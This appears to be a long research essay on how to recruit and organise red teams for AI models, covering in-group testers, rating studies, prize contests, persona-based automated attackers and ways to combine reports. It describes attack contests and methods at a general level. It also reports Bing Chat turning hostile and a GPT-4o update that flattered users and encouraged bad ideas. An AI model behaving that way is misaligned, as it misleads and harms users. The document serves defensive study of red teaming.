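| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Software and image analysis | 13.5% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Passwords and account security | 2.6% | 0.2% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| Gender and race bias, mainly about women | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% |
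| Racism | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 16.2% |

The three red teams were made up of very different people: online crowdworkers, visitors to a hacker conference, and a group recruited for its demographic variety. Yet all three nearly ignored the subject that users flagged most. The STAR team spent over 40% of its dialogues on the two prejudice clusters because it was instructed to focus on them. Adding more Black or Asian testers would probably not have led it to find bad advice about money or relationships. More open instructions don't seem to solve the problem either, since the other two teams had them and their dialogues clustered around other subjects.

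This is suggestive, but it can't cleanly separate the effect of who the people were from the effect of their instructions, because both differed between sources, as did the models, dates and incentives. Users also ask for advice much more often than for help with crimes, so advice would attract many complaints even if the model rarely got it wrong. Users may have flagged some replies because they were useless rather than harmful. The cluster names also overlap, and including another cluster that contains recommendations would raise DEF CON's share to about 6%. STAR's testers couldn't upload files, which may be why none of their dialogues concerned software or images.

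Systematic instructions did reveal a pattern that individual testers might have missed. Neither race nor gender alone made a significant difference to how often the model produced hate or stereotypes. But when instructions combined the two, the model was more likely to stereotype women of colour than white men. Establishing this took many dialogues spread evenly over the combinations, so one tester's transcript couldn't have shown it.

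### Twenty graduates of regional universities

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how in-group testers come up with attacks. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans regard such people as less able, and the common word for their universities, *jibangdae*, is derogatory. After 20 minutes of training, each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to repeat the stereotype. The participants made 82 attempts and rated 52 as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as too ambiguous to judge.

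Participants drew ideas from their own experiences. One had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and built a scenario around this. Others treated a familiar feeling of unease as a sign to press further. Participants also objected to replies that an outsider might consider sensible, such as ones that accepted discrimination as a fact of life and advised graduates to overcome it by their own efforts.

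However, the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that these 20 people were better at the task than anyone else. Graduates of Seoul's elite universities might know the stereotype just as well, because they have heard their friends repeat it. Participants could also use prompt templates, which were general enough to help anybody.

The participants judged their own attacks, so their success rate depends both on how well they drew out biased replies and on how readily they saw replies as biased. Kim and colleagues found that people who were more sensitive to bias had more successes, with a correlation of 0.49. But a sensitive person would count more replies as biased even if her attacks worked no better than other people's. Outside raters would have separated the two effects by regrading every transcript, as a clinical panel could do for transcripts from doctors and engineers.

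### How much ratings differ between groups

Several larger studies have asked people to rate outputs without attacking a model themselves. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had a varied pool of Americans rate 350 adversarial conversations with a chatbot. They removed 19 raters for careless work, leaving 104 who had each rated every conversation. In-house safety experts also labelled the conversations and disagreed with the majority of the crowd on 34% of them. Of all the conversations, 30% were unsafe only according to the experts, and 4% only according to the crowd.

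So a varied crowd let through a lot that specialists objected to. Taking the majority's view probably contributed, because it hides any objection that fewer than half the raters share. The study also didn't match raters to the groups the conversations were about, so it measures the effect of a varied crowd more than the effect of being targeted by a harm.

A later study of AI-generated images seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 1,000 images from 637 people, spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. The images came from the Adversarial Nibbler contest, where raters trained in safety policy had already judged them. Those raters and two automatic classifiers had missed many of the biased images that the 637 people considered harmful.

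Part of this result comes from how the researchers chose the images. They preferred images that people disagreed about, especially ones that the original contestant had called unsafe but most of the trained raters had called safe. The trained raters were therefore bound to look lenient. The researchers also point out that they had no demographic information about the trained raters, so they couldn't separate the effect of policy training from that of background.

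The differences between demographic groups in this study were real but small. A randomly chosen woman had a 55% chance of giving a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man, where 50% would mean no difference. For a Black rater compared with a white rater, the figure was 57%. When raters were asked how harmful *other people* would find the image, these figures fell to 52% and 53%. People apparently have some idea of what others would object to, and testers might find more harms if their instructions asked them to think about it.

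Small average differences can still matter for coverage because they may be concentrated in a few outputs. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters. Of the 450 bias images, all-Black, all-Latino and all-South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else would probably have passed. That is only about 6% of the images, but a team without such raters could miss the same ones every time.

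Relevant experience may also matter more than demographic labels. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI were. The requests' content explained 27% of the variation in scores, while the raters' traits explained only 2%, or 7% when the model allowed for combinations of traits. Experience of toxic behaviour online was among the strongest personal predictors of a high score, while race and sexual orientation did not predict scores on their own. Raters who weren't straight reported more experience of online toxicity, so a recruiter who looks only at identity may be using a rough proxy for experience. However, the requests covered many kinds of harm, and the study wasn't designed to test how people judge attacks on their own group.

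### Sensitivity and false alarms

Kim and colleagues treat STAR's ratings as evidence of expertise that comes from lived experience, but in-group raters may simply be readier to object. In STAR, in-group raters flagged 50% of dialogues as hate speech and outsiders flagged 41%. Suppose that 45 of every 100 dialogues really contain hate speech. The in-group raters might have caught all 45 and raised 5 false alarms, while the outsiders caught 36 and also raised 5. Or both groups might have caught the same 36, with the in-group raters raising 14 false alarms and the outsiders 5. Both cases produce the same percentages, so STAR's percentages can't be used to distinguish them.

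One experiment suggests that people notice more of the abuse aimed at their own group but are also slightly more likely to mistake criticism of it for abuse. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) asked supporters and opponents of vaccination to flag comments aimed at their own side or the other. They flagged 55.3% of the abuse aimed at their own side and 49.4% of the abuse aimed at the other. They also flagged 2.8% of comments that merely criticised their own side, compared with 0.4% of those that criticised the other. If abuse and criticism were equally common, about 5% of the flags people raised on behalf of their own side would fall on mere criticism, compared with less than 1% of those they raised for the other. These results may not apply to groups defined by race or disability, because people who have suffered serious discrimination may have learned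 to distinguish abuse from criticism better than these participants did.

Other studies find that people aren't always more sensitive to harm aimed at their own group. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024) analysed about 136,000 judgements of social media posts and found only a mild tendency for raters to be more sensitive when their own group was the target, with exceptions. They compared how often each of two groups of raters gave the harsher label when the groups disagreed. This shows which group is stricter without assuming that either is right.

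Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, found the reverse for some groups. They had three in-group raters and three outsiders judge each of 6,822 machine-written posts, some with added context. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than in-group raters to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asians. Overall, the two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. The direction of disagreement for particular groups is more informative than this total, because panels of three often disagree by chance. If every rater had a 30% chance of calling a post toxic, two panels from the same population would reach different majorities about a third of the time.

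Groups with similar average scores can also react differently to content. In a large collection of hate speech ratings, *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) reports that white and non-white raters gave nearly equal average scores but differed in which features of a comment went with a high score. A company that compared only the averages might conclude that whom it hired made no difference. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) proposes comparing how strongly each group's scores respond to the severity of the content. This is more useful because a group whose scores rise as the content gets worse is more helpful than one that gives high scores to everything.

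False alarms are also less of a problem for a red team than for a content filter. A reviewer can discard a mistaken report in a few minutes, whereas a failure that nobody reports may reach users. False alarms matter more if the developer trains a filter on unchecked reports, because the filter will repeat each mistake many times.

### Who has standing to decide

Another reply to the sceptic is that no independent fact settles whether a remark demeans a group, so "false alarm" may be the wrong term. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the judgements of affected communities are more legitimate on this question, and Suvarna and colleagues treat in-group ratings as the correct answers when testing automatic filters. On this view, a company should ask disabled people whether a joke about disability is demeaning because they are the people it affects, even if they are no better than others at predicting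 what most people would say.

This is a good argument for giving in-group testers a strong say in what counts as a failure, but it doesn't show that they will find more failures. It also applies only to some harms. Believers should have part of the say in whether a description of their religious festival is insulting. But the safety of advice about insulin depends on how insulin affects the body, and people don't learn enough about that from having diabetes to be qualified to calculate someone else's dose.

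Standing also gives people the right to say that something is harmless. Suvarna and colleagues describe how filters that misclassify dialect or reclaimed slurs (insults that a group has adopted for its own use) can silence the people they are supposed to protect. If outsiders overestimate the harm in posts about Black people, Black testers may remove complaints from the list as well as add them.

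Members of a group disagree with each other, which is a harder problem. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) makes this point about reclaimed slurs and criticises studies that divide raters only into in-group and out-group. Even in ModelCitizens, agreement among raters was only moderate. One gay tester therefore can't settle what gay people in general find acceptable, and a company that asks several has to decide what to do when they disagree.

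### What the work costs in-group testers

In-group testers have to make a model insult people like themselves and then read the insults closely. Kim and colleagues measured how their participants felt before and after 45 minutes of testing. Distress rose by 1.08 standard deviations of the individual changes, a large effect. If those changes followed a bell curve, about 17 of the 20 participants would have ended up more distressed than they began. Negative feelings rose by about as much. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group, but their personal self-esteem did not change significantly.

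Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend further support. Some took the model's replies as evidence of what other people secretly think. One said "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me", because the model had learned from so many people. Even a participant whose attacks never worked felt ashamed of having tried so hard to make the model call him inferior.

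Most participants nevertheless viewed the experience positively. Fourteen wanted more time, and many were proud of using painful experiences to protect others. The study doesn't show whether the distress lasted, because nobody followed up with the participants. Without a comparison group, it also can't separate the distress of being the target from the distress anyone would feel after spending 45 minutes producing hostile text.

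Kim and colleagues warned applicants in advance, had researchers trained in counselling psychology watch for distress, paid people in full if they stopped early, and ended with a breathing exercise and a debriefing. They also suggest rewarding testers for recording good replies, so that success doesn't always mean being insulted. Before the study began, they excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. This was a sensible precaution, but it means a responsible company may have to leave out some of the people a stereotype has hurt most, who may know things about it that others don't.

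Pay and freedom to refuse matter too. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues compare red teaming with content moderation, where companies were slow to recognise the psychological harm to workers, in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024). They point out that employees may not be able to refuse a request to test, and warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can easily become transactional. A company with one Muslim employee on its safety team might ask her to test every prompt about Islam, which would be unfair to her.

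Some companies might hope to spare people by having a language model stand in for in-group testers. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) already uses models as raters, on a benchmark built by reworking and expanding the DICES conversations. But Giorgi and colleagues found that models told to adopt a demographic identity had different biases from the people they were imitating. In the study of AI-generated images, telling a small model which group to represent raised its rank correlation with that group's ratings from about 0.02 to 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement. Newer and larger models may do better, but a company would have to compare their ratings with those of real group members to find out.

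## Ways to recruit a red team, compared

Credentials, nationality and experience of discrimination each help testers find some failures, but none reliably shows who will find what the rest of a team misses. A company therefore has to consider how to recruit as well as whom. It can invite specialists, hold a prize contest, set quotas for countries or groups, choose users at random, pick whoever adds most in a trial, or use AI models as attackers. The comparison below is rough because nobody seems to have tried all six on the same model.

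| Design | What it finds best | Cost | Secrecy | Harm to testers | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited specialists | Failures in their own fields | High per hour | Good, through contracts | Moderate, and easy to monitor | The developer invites experts who share its views |
| Open prize contest | Failures that a judge can confirm quickly | Low per success | Poor, unless models have code names | Hard to monitor | Entrants submit small variations of one attack |
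| Quotas for countries or groups | Local and group-specific failures | Moderate | Moderate | High for in-group testers | The developer fills the quota with similar people |
| Random users | Common failures in ordinary use | High per rare failure | Poor | Falls on unprepared people | Difficult, unless many people decline |
| Selection by added coverage | Failures like the planted ones | High at the start | Moderate, since every applicant sees the trial model | Also falls on applicants who are not hired | Applicants leak the planted failures |
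| AI testers | Variations on known harms | Low per attempt | Good | Low, though people still read the results | Attacks satisfy an automatic judge without doing harm |

### Specialists, quotas and random users

Invited specialists can sign contracts, so a company can safely show them an unfinished model. The main weakness is that the company's staff choose them, so the staff's blind spots can carry over to the team. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of 15 people who red team generative AI, reports that few of them used research on users to decide which harms to look for. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) adds that most employees who do this work have limited knowledge of languages, history, law and ethics.

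Quotas guarantee who is on a team but not what they do. A company could fill a quota for testers from 20 countries with 20 graduate students in London who all test in English. A quota that specifies the task, such as two people who will test in Kannada on questions about family life, would be harder to evade than a quota of two Indians. It would also encourage testers to use what they know, as the coaching in PLACES did. Another drawback of quotas for targeted groups is that testers from those groups can find the work distressing.

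A random sample of users would show which problems ordinary people run into. Suppose one user in 1,000 would meet a certain failure during a trial. A sample of 300 users has about a 26% chance of including somebody who meets it, and the company would need about 3,000 users for a 95% chance. If the model later has 10 million users, the same failure could reach 10,000 of them. Random sampling therefore takes many users to find rare failures, but it is a good way to find common ones that specialists ignore. Even a modest sample might have turned up the bad advice that all three red teams in the STAR comparison nearly ignored.

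Users also rarely behave like determined attackers, and they may not recognise a dangerous answer about medicine. One interviewee in *Organization Matters* described a compromise in which users join a team of professionals specifically to be disruptive.

### Bug bounties and prize contests

Open recruitment has a long record in computer security, where many companies pay bug bounties to anyone who reports a flaw. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne. The number of flaws found in a programme rose with the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so twice as many researchers found about 2.14 times as many flaws.

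These programmes had different lists of failures, so the result doesn't show that one company could more than double its finds by doubling its researchers. A company with a lot of software probably has more flaws and attracts more researchers, and it keeps adding new code. The coverage formula, in which each extra tester adds less than the one before, applies to a fixed list of failures, so the result need not contradict it.

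The evidence about individuals is more useful to a recruiter. No single researcher found most of the flaws in a programme, and each could expect to find only a limited number before moving to another programme. Discoveries surged after a programme opened, then fell to roughly 40% of the first-week rate after ten weeks. Each new programme that opened in a given month was associated with about one fewer report to each existing programme.

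Maillart and colleagues conclude that researchers complement each other, because each has different skills and habits and soon runs out of new finds. They advise companies to spend money on attracting new researchers instead of keeping those who have already done well. They also criticise Uber for using its programme to choose people to hire, which could discourage everybody who doesn't expect a job. They add that invitation-only programmes reduce the pool of researchers and that selecting whom to invite is costly.

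The same pattern could also arise if researchers leave a programme for one where money is easier to earn, rather than because they have run out of ideas. Maillart and colleagues had no data on hours worked, so they couldn't fully separate the two explanations. If money is the reason, a red team could keep finding failures by paying its existing members more for later finds, but if ideas run out, it needs new members.

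Gray Swan runs the best-documented prize contests for attacking AI models. Its March–April 2025 contest had almost 2,000 participants, who made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. The later contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe was smaller and offered $40,000 in prizes. In October 2026 Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

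Contests look very cheap per success, but their costs are hard to compare with those of hired professionals. The prize money comes to about $2.80 per successful attack in the 2025 contest and $4.60 in the later one, while the professionals in *Render Before Reading* cost about $52 per successful strategy. The contest figures leave out what Gray Swan spent on building and judging the contests. They also count attacks rather than strategies, so a contest may record hundreds of successes that all exploit the same weakness. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but an attack with one changed character would still have counted as new.

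Successes also came disproportionately from a few people. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. Four of the families each came entirely from one participant. The largest worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If its author had not taken part, the contest might have missed a weakness that many models shared, though another participant might also have found it.

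One argument for large contests is that an organiser can't easily tell in advance which participants will matter most. The best performer in Gray Swan's original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom few companies would have invited. In a security contest where people worked with AI, eight of the ten highest scorers had attended two or fewer such contests before, according to *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), though that may partly reflect how many newcomers took part. Knowledge still mattered, since 85% of the participants who reported no expertise in either AI or security contests completed at most one challenge.

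Headcounts can make a contest look bigger than it is, though. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) describes a contest with 504 registrations, in which 217 people solved at least one challenge and 72 solved all eleven. Gray Swan's community has about 15,000 members, but its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do the work. Attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did in 2024. Gray Swan has responded by offering beginners' challenges and training certificates, and Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience.

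Secrecy limits what public contests can test. The 2025 contest included several unreleased models under code names, but Gray Swan's public platform now offers only versions with safeguards. For models without safeguards, Gray Swan sometimes runs private contests, where it vets participants and requires confidentiality. A private contest keeps some of the competition but loses the chance that an unknown outsider, such as a lawyer, will join.

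### Choosing whoever adds most

A company could also choose testers directly for what they add to a team. It would first run a pilot in which every applicant attacks a model containing planted failures, which are known failures that the organisers have put or left there. The organisers would then build the team one person at a time:

1. Hire the applicant who found the most planted failures, weighted by importance if the company wishes.
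2. Cross those failures off the list.
3. Hire whoever found the most of what remains.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the team is full or nobody adds anything.

Suppose three candidates look for five planted failures. A finds the first four, B finds the first three, and C finds only the fifth. A company that hired the two top scorers would choose A and B, who find four failures between them. If it selected for added coverage instead, it would choose A and then C, who has the lowest score but finds the one failure A missed, so the team would find all five.

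Computer scientists call this a greedy algorithm because it takes the largest immediate gain at each step. It doesn't always find the best team. Suppose X finds failures 1 to 4, Y finds 1, 2 and 5, and Z finds 3, 4 and 6. For a team of two, the algorithm picks X first and reaches only five failures, but Y and Z together would have found all six.

The algorithm can't do much worse than that, however. Imagine the best possible team of $k$ people. At any point, adding all of them to the current team would bring its coverage up to at least the best possible level, so at least one of them must close $1/k$ of the remaining gap. The algorithm picks somebody who closes at least as much. After $k$ rounds, the remaining gap is therefore at most

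$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^k < \frac{1}{e} \approx 37\%$$

of the best possible coverage, so the team achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best. For a team of two, the guarantee is 75%.

The guarantee holds only if a new member never reduces coverage and the gain from adding a particular person never grows as the team gets larger. Teams whose members work separately and pool their lists meet both conditions, but teams that work together may not. For example, if one tester can only provoke an insult and a colleague can only recognise it, each would score zero in a pilot, and the algorithm would select neither.

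The organisers must also measure each person's contribution accurately, which is difficult in a short pilot because lucky applicants can look skilled. Suppose 40 applicants each have a 50% chance of finding each of 20 planted failures. The luckiest will probably find 14 or 15. Another applicant will almost certainly have found all, or all but one, of the failures that person missed, so the chosen pair will appear to cover 19 or 20. But they would find only 75% of new failures of the same difficulty, on average. The company could guard against this by using half the planted failures to choose the team and the other half to check its coverage.

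A pilot is also expensive. If 40 applicants each work five hours at $100 an hour, it costs $20,000 before the real testing begins. The company has to pay people it won't hire, and some of them may tell later applicants what to look for.

The most serious weakness is that organisers can plant only failures they already know about. An applicant who would notice that a model gives every Indian bride a North Indian wedding gets no credit for it if no planted failure concerns India. The 63% guarantee covers only the planted failures, and it extends to unknown ones only if people who find different planted failures also tend to find different unknown ones. Nobody seems to have tested this for red teams.

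Organisers can reduce this problem in several ways. Outsiders could plant some of the failures without telling the developer's staff what they are. The developer could instead use an old model with no planted failures and count the failures that users discovered after its release. It could also choose eight of the ten members for the coverage they add and draw the other two at random from the remaining applicants, in case the pilot tested for the wrong things.

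The choice of model matters too. In Gray Swan's later contest, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to attack, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Dziemian and colleagues found that none of the successful attacks they took from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A pilot on a weak model might therefore select people whose methods fail on a stronger one.

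### When individual scores are enough

A company could save a lot of work by scoring each applicant and hiring the top scorers. *Team Performance with Test Scores* (Kleinberg and Raghu, 2015) shows that whether this succeeds depends on what the company wants from the team.

Hiring testers by average performance is ideal if an organization wants the largest total output and members' outputs simply add up. It can be a terrible method if the organization wants the single best result. Suppose a steady tester always finds a failure with a severity of 1.1, while an erratic one has a 1% chance of finding a failure with a severity of 100 and otherwise finds nothing. The steady tester has the higher average, 1.1 against 1. But the worst failure found by ten steady testers always has a severity of 1.1, while the worst found by ten erratic testers, if their luck is independent, has an average severity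 of about 9.6.

For this goal, Kleinberg and Raghu propose a test of potential, which scores each applicant by the best result they could expect from as many independent attempts as the team has members. With ten attempts, the steady tester scores 1.1 and the erratic one 9.6, so the company would hire the right people. If it wanted the five worst failures from a team of ten, it would instead score each applicant by the best result expected from two attempts.

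Kleinberg and Raghu prove that a team chosen this way always achieves at least a fixed share of the best possible result, whatever the team's size. The share they prove is only about one-thirtieth, so the theorem matters mainly because it shows that a guarantee exists. Choosing by average performance gives no such guarantee, since a team of ten may achieve only a tenth of the best possible result and a team of 100 only a hundredth. They also show that no individual test can guarantee more than eight-ninths of the best result.

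Most red teams, however, want to find many different failures, and no method of scoring applicants individually can select for that coverage in general. Kleinberg and Raghu's proof uses applicants in groups of near-copies. Suppose a company wants ten people, and each group has its own 11 perspectives, with each member holding a different set of ten. Whatever scoring rule the company uses, there is a set of applicants for which the ten highest scorers all come from one group. Together they have 11 perspectives, whereas ten people from ten different groups would have 100.

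The example is extreme, and hiring by individual score may work much better with a real pool of applicants. If testers differ mainly in general skill and rarely share blind spots, hiring the highest scorers should work fairly well. But a company can't tell from the scores alone whether its applicants are like this. It has to record which failures each applicant found, and with those records, choosing testers by the coverage each would add takes little extra effort.

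The theorem also applies to better versions of the usual tests. A more careful interview, a longer exam or a measure of potential still gives each person a single score, and you can't tell from two people's scores whether they know the same things. The same is true of experts' scores on calibration questions.

### Whether AI testers fill the gaps

These choices could matter less if AI testers found whatever people miss. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) argues for combining human testers with automation because people are expensive, slow and inconsistent. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared human and automated attacks on the same challenges and found that the automated ones succeeded more often on most of them. Automation generally did best on tasks that required systematic search, while people sometimes did better on those that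 required a new idea.

Results from ordinary hacking contests are similar. In *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that teams with AI solved challenges faster, but the top human team solved more. Both comparisons used prewritten challenges, so neither shows who would be better at thinking of a new kind of harm.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple have tried to give AI testers some of the variety of a human team. Their method, PersonaTeaming, starts with up to 150 harmful requests from an existing collection. A language model rewrites each request as a particular persona might put it, and another model judges whether the tested model's reply is unsafe. Some personas are experts in manipulation, such as a political strategist, and others are ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor. In one version the researchers write the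 persona, and in another a model invents a new one to suit each request.

*Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on GPT-4o, and *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) extended it to six models from three companies. Both compared it with RainbowPlus, an existing method that varies the type of harm and style of attack but has no personas. The variety score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the requests share fewer words.

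| Persona added to RainbowPlus | Success, 2025 | Variety, 2025 | Success, 2026 | Variety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 | 15% | 0.59 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 0.49 | 21% | 0.55 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 | 26% | 0.58 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 | 14% | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 | 13% | 0.63 |
| Invented experts | 23% | 0.62 | 22% | 0.63 |
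| Invented users | 15% | 0.67 | 16% | 0.67 |

The expert personas succeeded more often than the ordinary users, but using a single expert persona made the requests less varied. Inventing new experts improved both success and variety in both studies. The two fixed user personas helped slightly in 2025, but fell below the baseline when the researchers averaged over six models.

We can learn little about coverage from these measures. A strategist and a yoga instructor could use different words to expose the same failure, and the variety score would rise. Every request also starts from a list of known harms, so the method mostly searches for new ways to reach failures that people have already imagined. A better measure would be the number of distinct failures that the personas found and RainbowPlus didn't.

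Neither study tested whether a simulated yoga instructor attacks a model as real yoga instructors would. There is some evidence that the personas differ from real people. Deng and colleagues describe some of the personas as stereotypical, and one of the 11 professionals who tried the tool said most of its requests sounded as if they were written by outsiders describing a group, not members of it. Giorgi and colleagues found a similar mismatch when models imitated raters of hate speech. Researchers could test this directly by having 30 real and 30 simulated yoga instructors attack the same model, then comparing which failures each group found.

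The personas may be more useful as prompts for human testers. All 11 professionals were surprised by requests that the tool generated from personas they had written. Those who edited the requests more had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer. This is a hint at most, because there were only 11 people and all of them used the tool last, after practising with two other methods. Participants were also more willing to push towards sensitive content when writing about a fictional person than when writing as themselves, so personas might make some testing less distressing.

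AI testers can also share blind spots, as the models in *HoF-Bench* may have done. A thousand personas that run on one model have only that model's knowledge. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o wrote the attacks, received them and judged the replies. If GPT-4o failed to recognise that a phrase was insulting in Ghana, it would be unlikely to try the phrase or to mark a reply containing it as a failure. In the 2026 study, GPT-4o still wrote the attacks and judged the replies for all six models.

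If one model can't recognise a fifth of another's failures, it can find at most 80% of them, however many personas it imitates. Once it reaches that limit, more personas would add nothing, but a human tester who finds 30% of the remaining failures would add six percentage points. A second AI tester would help only if it recognised some of the failures the first can't. Models from the same developer are probably a poor choice, since they tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks in Gray Swan's 2025 contest, though being vulnerable to an attack isn't the same as failing to think of it.

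An AI tester that varies its attacks may also succeed less often. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran several models repeatedly against the same insecure software. In 85% of its runs, Gemini Flash-Lite fully broke in. GPT-4o-mini did so in only 56%, but it took 98 different routes in 100 runs. A company should prefer Gemini Flash-Lite if it wants to confirm a known weakness, but may prefer GPT-4o-mini if it wants to find new routes.

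Of the 15 people interviewed for *Organization Matters*, 11 had high hopes for automation but had not come to rely on it. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should help people develop their skills and leave important decisions to them. If AI takes over all the easy attacks, newcomers will have less to practise on, and companies may later struggle to find people for the work that AI still does badly.

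### What users find after release

Contests and automated attackers find huge numbers of variations on known attacks, so a company that hires the wrong security experts has a good chance of learning about such weaknesses anyway. The argument that recruitment biases discovery is therefore too strong in its third premise, which was that nothing else before release catches what a red team misses. The premise is much more plausible for kinds of harm that nobody has listed, because the fixed tests, the contest scenarios and the requests that AI testers rewrite all start from a list of harms.

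When users are the first to report a failure, it has got past every earlier check. Microsoft had red-teamed Bing Chat, but in February 2023 people trying it found that it could become hostile or declare its love for them in long conversations. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good.

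Neither case is good evidence that the company recruited the wrong people. Testers didn't need specialist knowledge to notice that Bing Chat was behaving strangely, but they did need to talk to it for long enough, and similar people with different instructions might have done so. In OpenAI's case, the testers did notice something, but the company gave more weight to its other evidence, so a broader team would have helped only if OpenAI had listened to it.

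These cases are also a poor sample because they are the ones that became news. A failure that affects English-speaking journalists is much more likely to become public than one that affects farmers who write in Telugu. Public reports therefore probably undercount the failures that a red team recruited from more places would have caught.

Some harms are difficult for any red team to find before release. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks*, by Hicks, Guest and colleagues, reports a 2023 workshop's conclusion that red teaming is useful for assessing known risks but limited for unknown or chronic ones. For example, a user might take months to become dependent on a chatbot, so a tester with 40 hours could not observe it. Other failures come from the way an organisation uses a model. Majumdar and colleagues argue that teams that include legal, policy and technical staff should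 question a system from its first design to its retirement, and that companies must keep monitoring it after release.

A company could use its own records to check how much recruitment matters. For each serious failure that users reported before testers did, it could ask what a tester would have needed to find it, such as knowledge of a language, experience in a profession, more time or different instructions. If most failures required knowledge that nobody on the team had, the company should recruit differently. If most required only more time or a longer conversation, it could keep the same people and change their task. The failures would also be useful in the next pilot, because the organisers did not think of them.

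## Ways to combine what red teamers report, compared

OpenAI overruled expert testers who felt that something was off when it released its flattering GPT-4o update. It in effect gave more weight to satisfied users in a small trial than to a few uneasy experts, and later described the release as "the wrong call". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the testers hadn't named sycophancy as the problem, and that some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI also had no pre-release test for sycophancy that could have supported their concerns.

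When a company combines red teamers' reports, it can overlook a failure that one of them noticed. This is a particular danger for a varied team, because the company recruits its members to notice things their colleagues don't. Many of the team's most useful reports will therefore each come from only one person.

### One report under four rules

In a hypothetical red team, only one member reads Telugu. She asks the model in Telugu for a wedding speech, and the speech contains a phrase that demeans the groom's caste. Four colleagues read her report with a translation in which the phrase looks harmless. How the company combines its testers' opinions determines what happens to her report.

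A developer could keep every report that its staff can reproduce. Suppose a red teamer reports a harmful phrase that appears in 30% of replies to the same request. If staff send the request ten more times, they have a 97% chance of seeing the phrase again. But they would keep a mistaken report about an equally common harmless phrase just as often, because repeating a request tests only whether the model produces the phrase regularly, not whether the phrase is harmful. The rule also discards rare failures. If the phrase appeared in only 1% of replies, staff would miss it in ten attempts 90% of the time, though a popular model could still produce it for thousands of users.

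Under majority rule, a report in a five-person red team needs three votes. If only one member reads Telugu and she reports a Telugu phrase, two colleagues who can't read it must vote with her.

The company could instead ask all five for a severity rating and give more weight to the ratings of those who did well on calibration questions. If the Telugu reader did badly on those questions, her rating may get no weight.

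Finally, the five could vote in private, discuss the report and vote in private again. The Telugu reader could explain the phrase, and her colleagues could change their minds without backing down in public.

The table compares these rules under invented assumptions. The tester who filed the report always stands by it. Each colleague accepts 80% of the real failures that anyone could recognise, 10% of those they lack the knowledge to recognise, and 10% of mistaken reports. After discussion, these figures rise to 95%, 60% and 20%. Under performance weighting, one of the five testers gets all the weight, and calibration is unrelated to knowing Telugu.

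| Rule | Misses an obvious failure | Misses a failure like the Telugu one | Accepts a mistaken report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep whatever recurs in ten attempts | 3% | 3% | 97% |
| Majority of five | 3% | 95% | 5% |
| Performance-weighted severity | 16% | 72% | 28% |
| Discussion, then a private majority vote | Under 1% | 18% | 18% |
| A second Telugu reader decides alone | 20% | 20% | 10% |

Majority rule works very well for obvious failures but very badly for the Telugu one. Requiring two votes instead of three wouldn't solve the problem, because the team would still miss 66% of such failures and would accept 34% of mistaken reports. The colleagues accept 10% of reports in Telugu whether or not the reports are correct, so their votes don't help identify which ones to believe.

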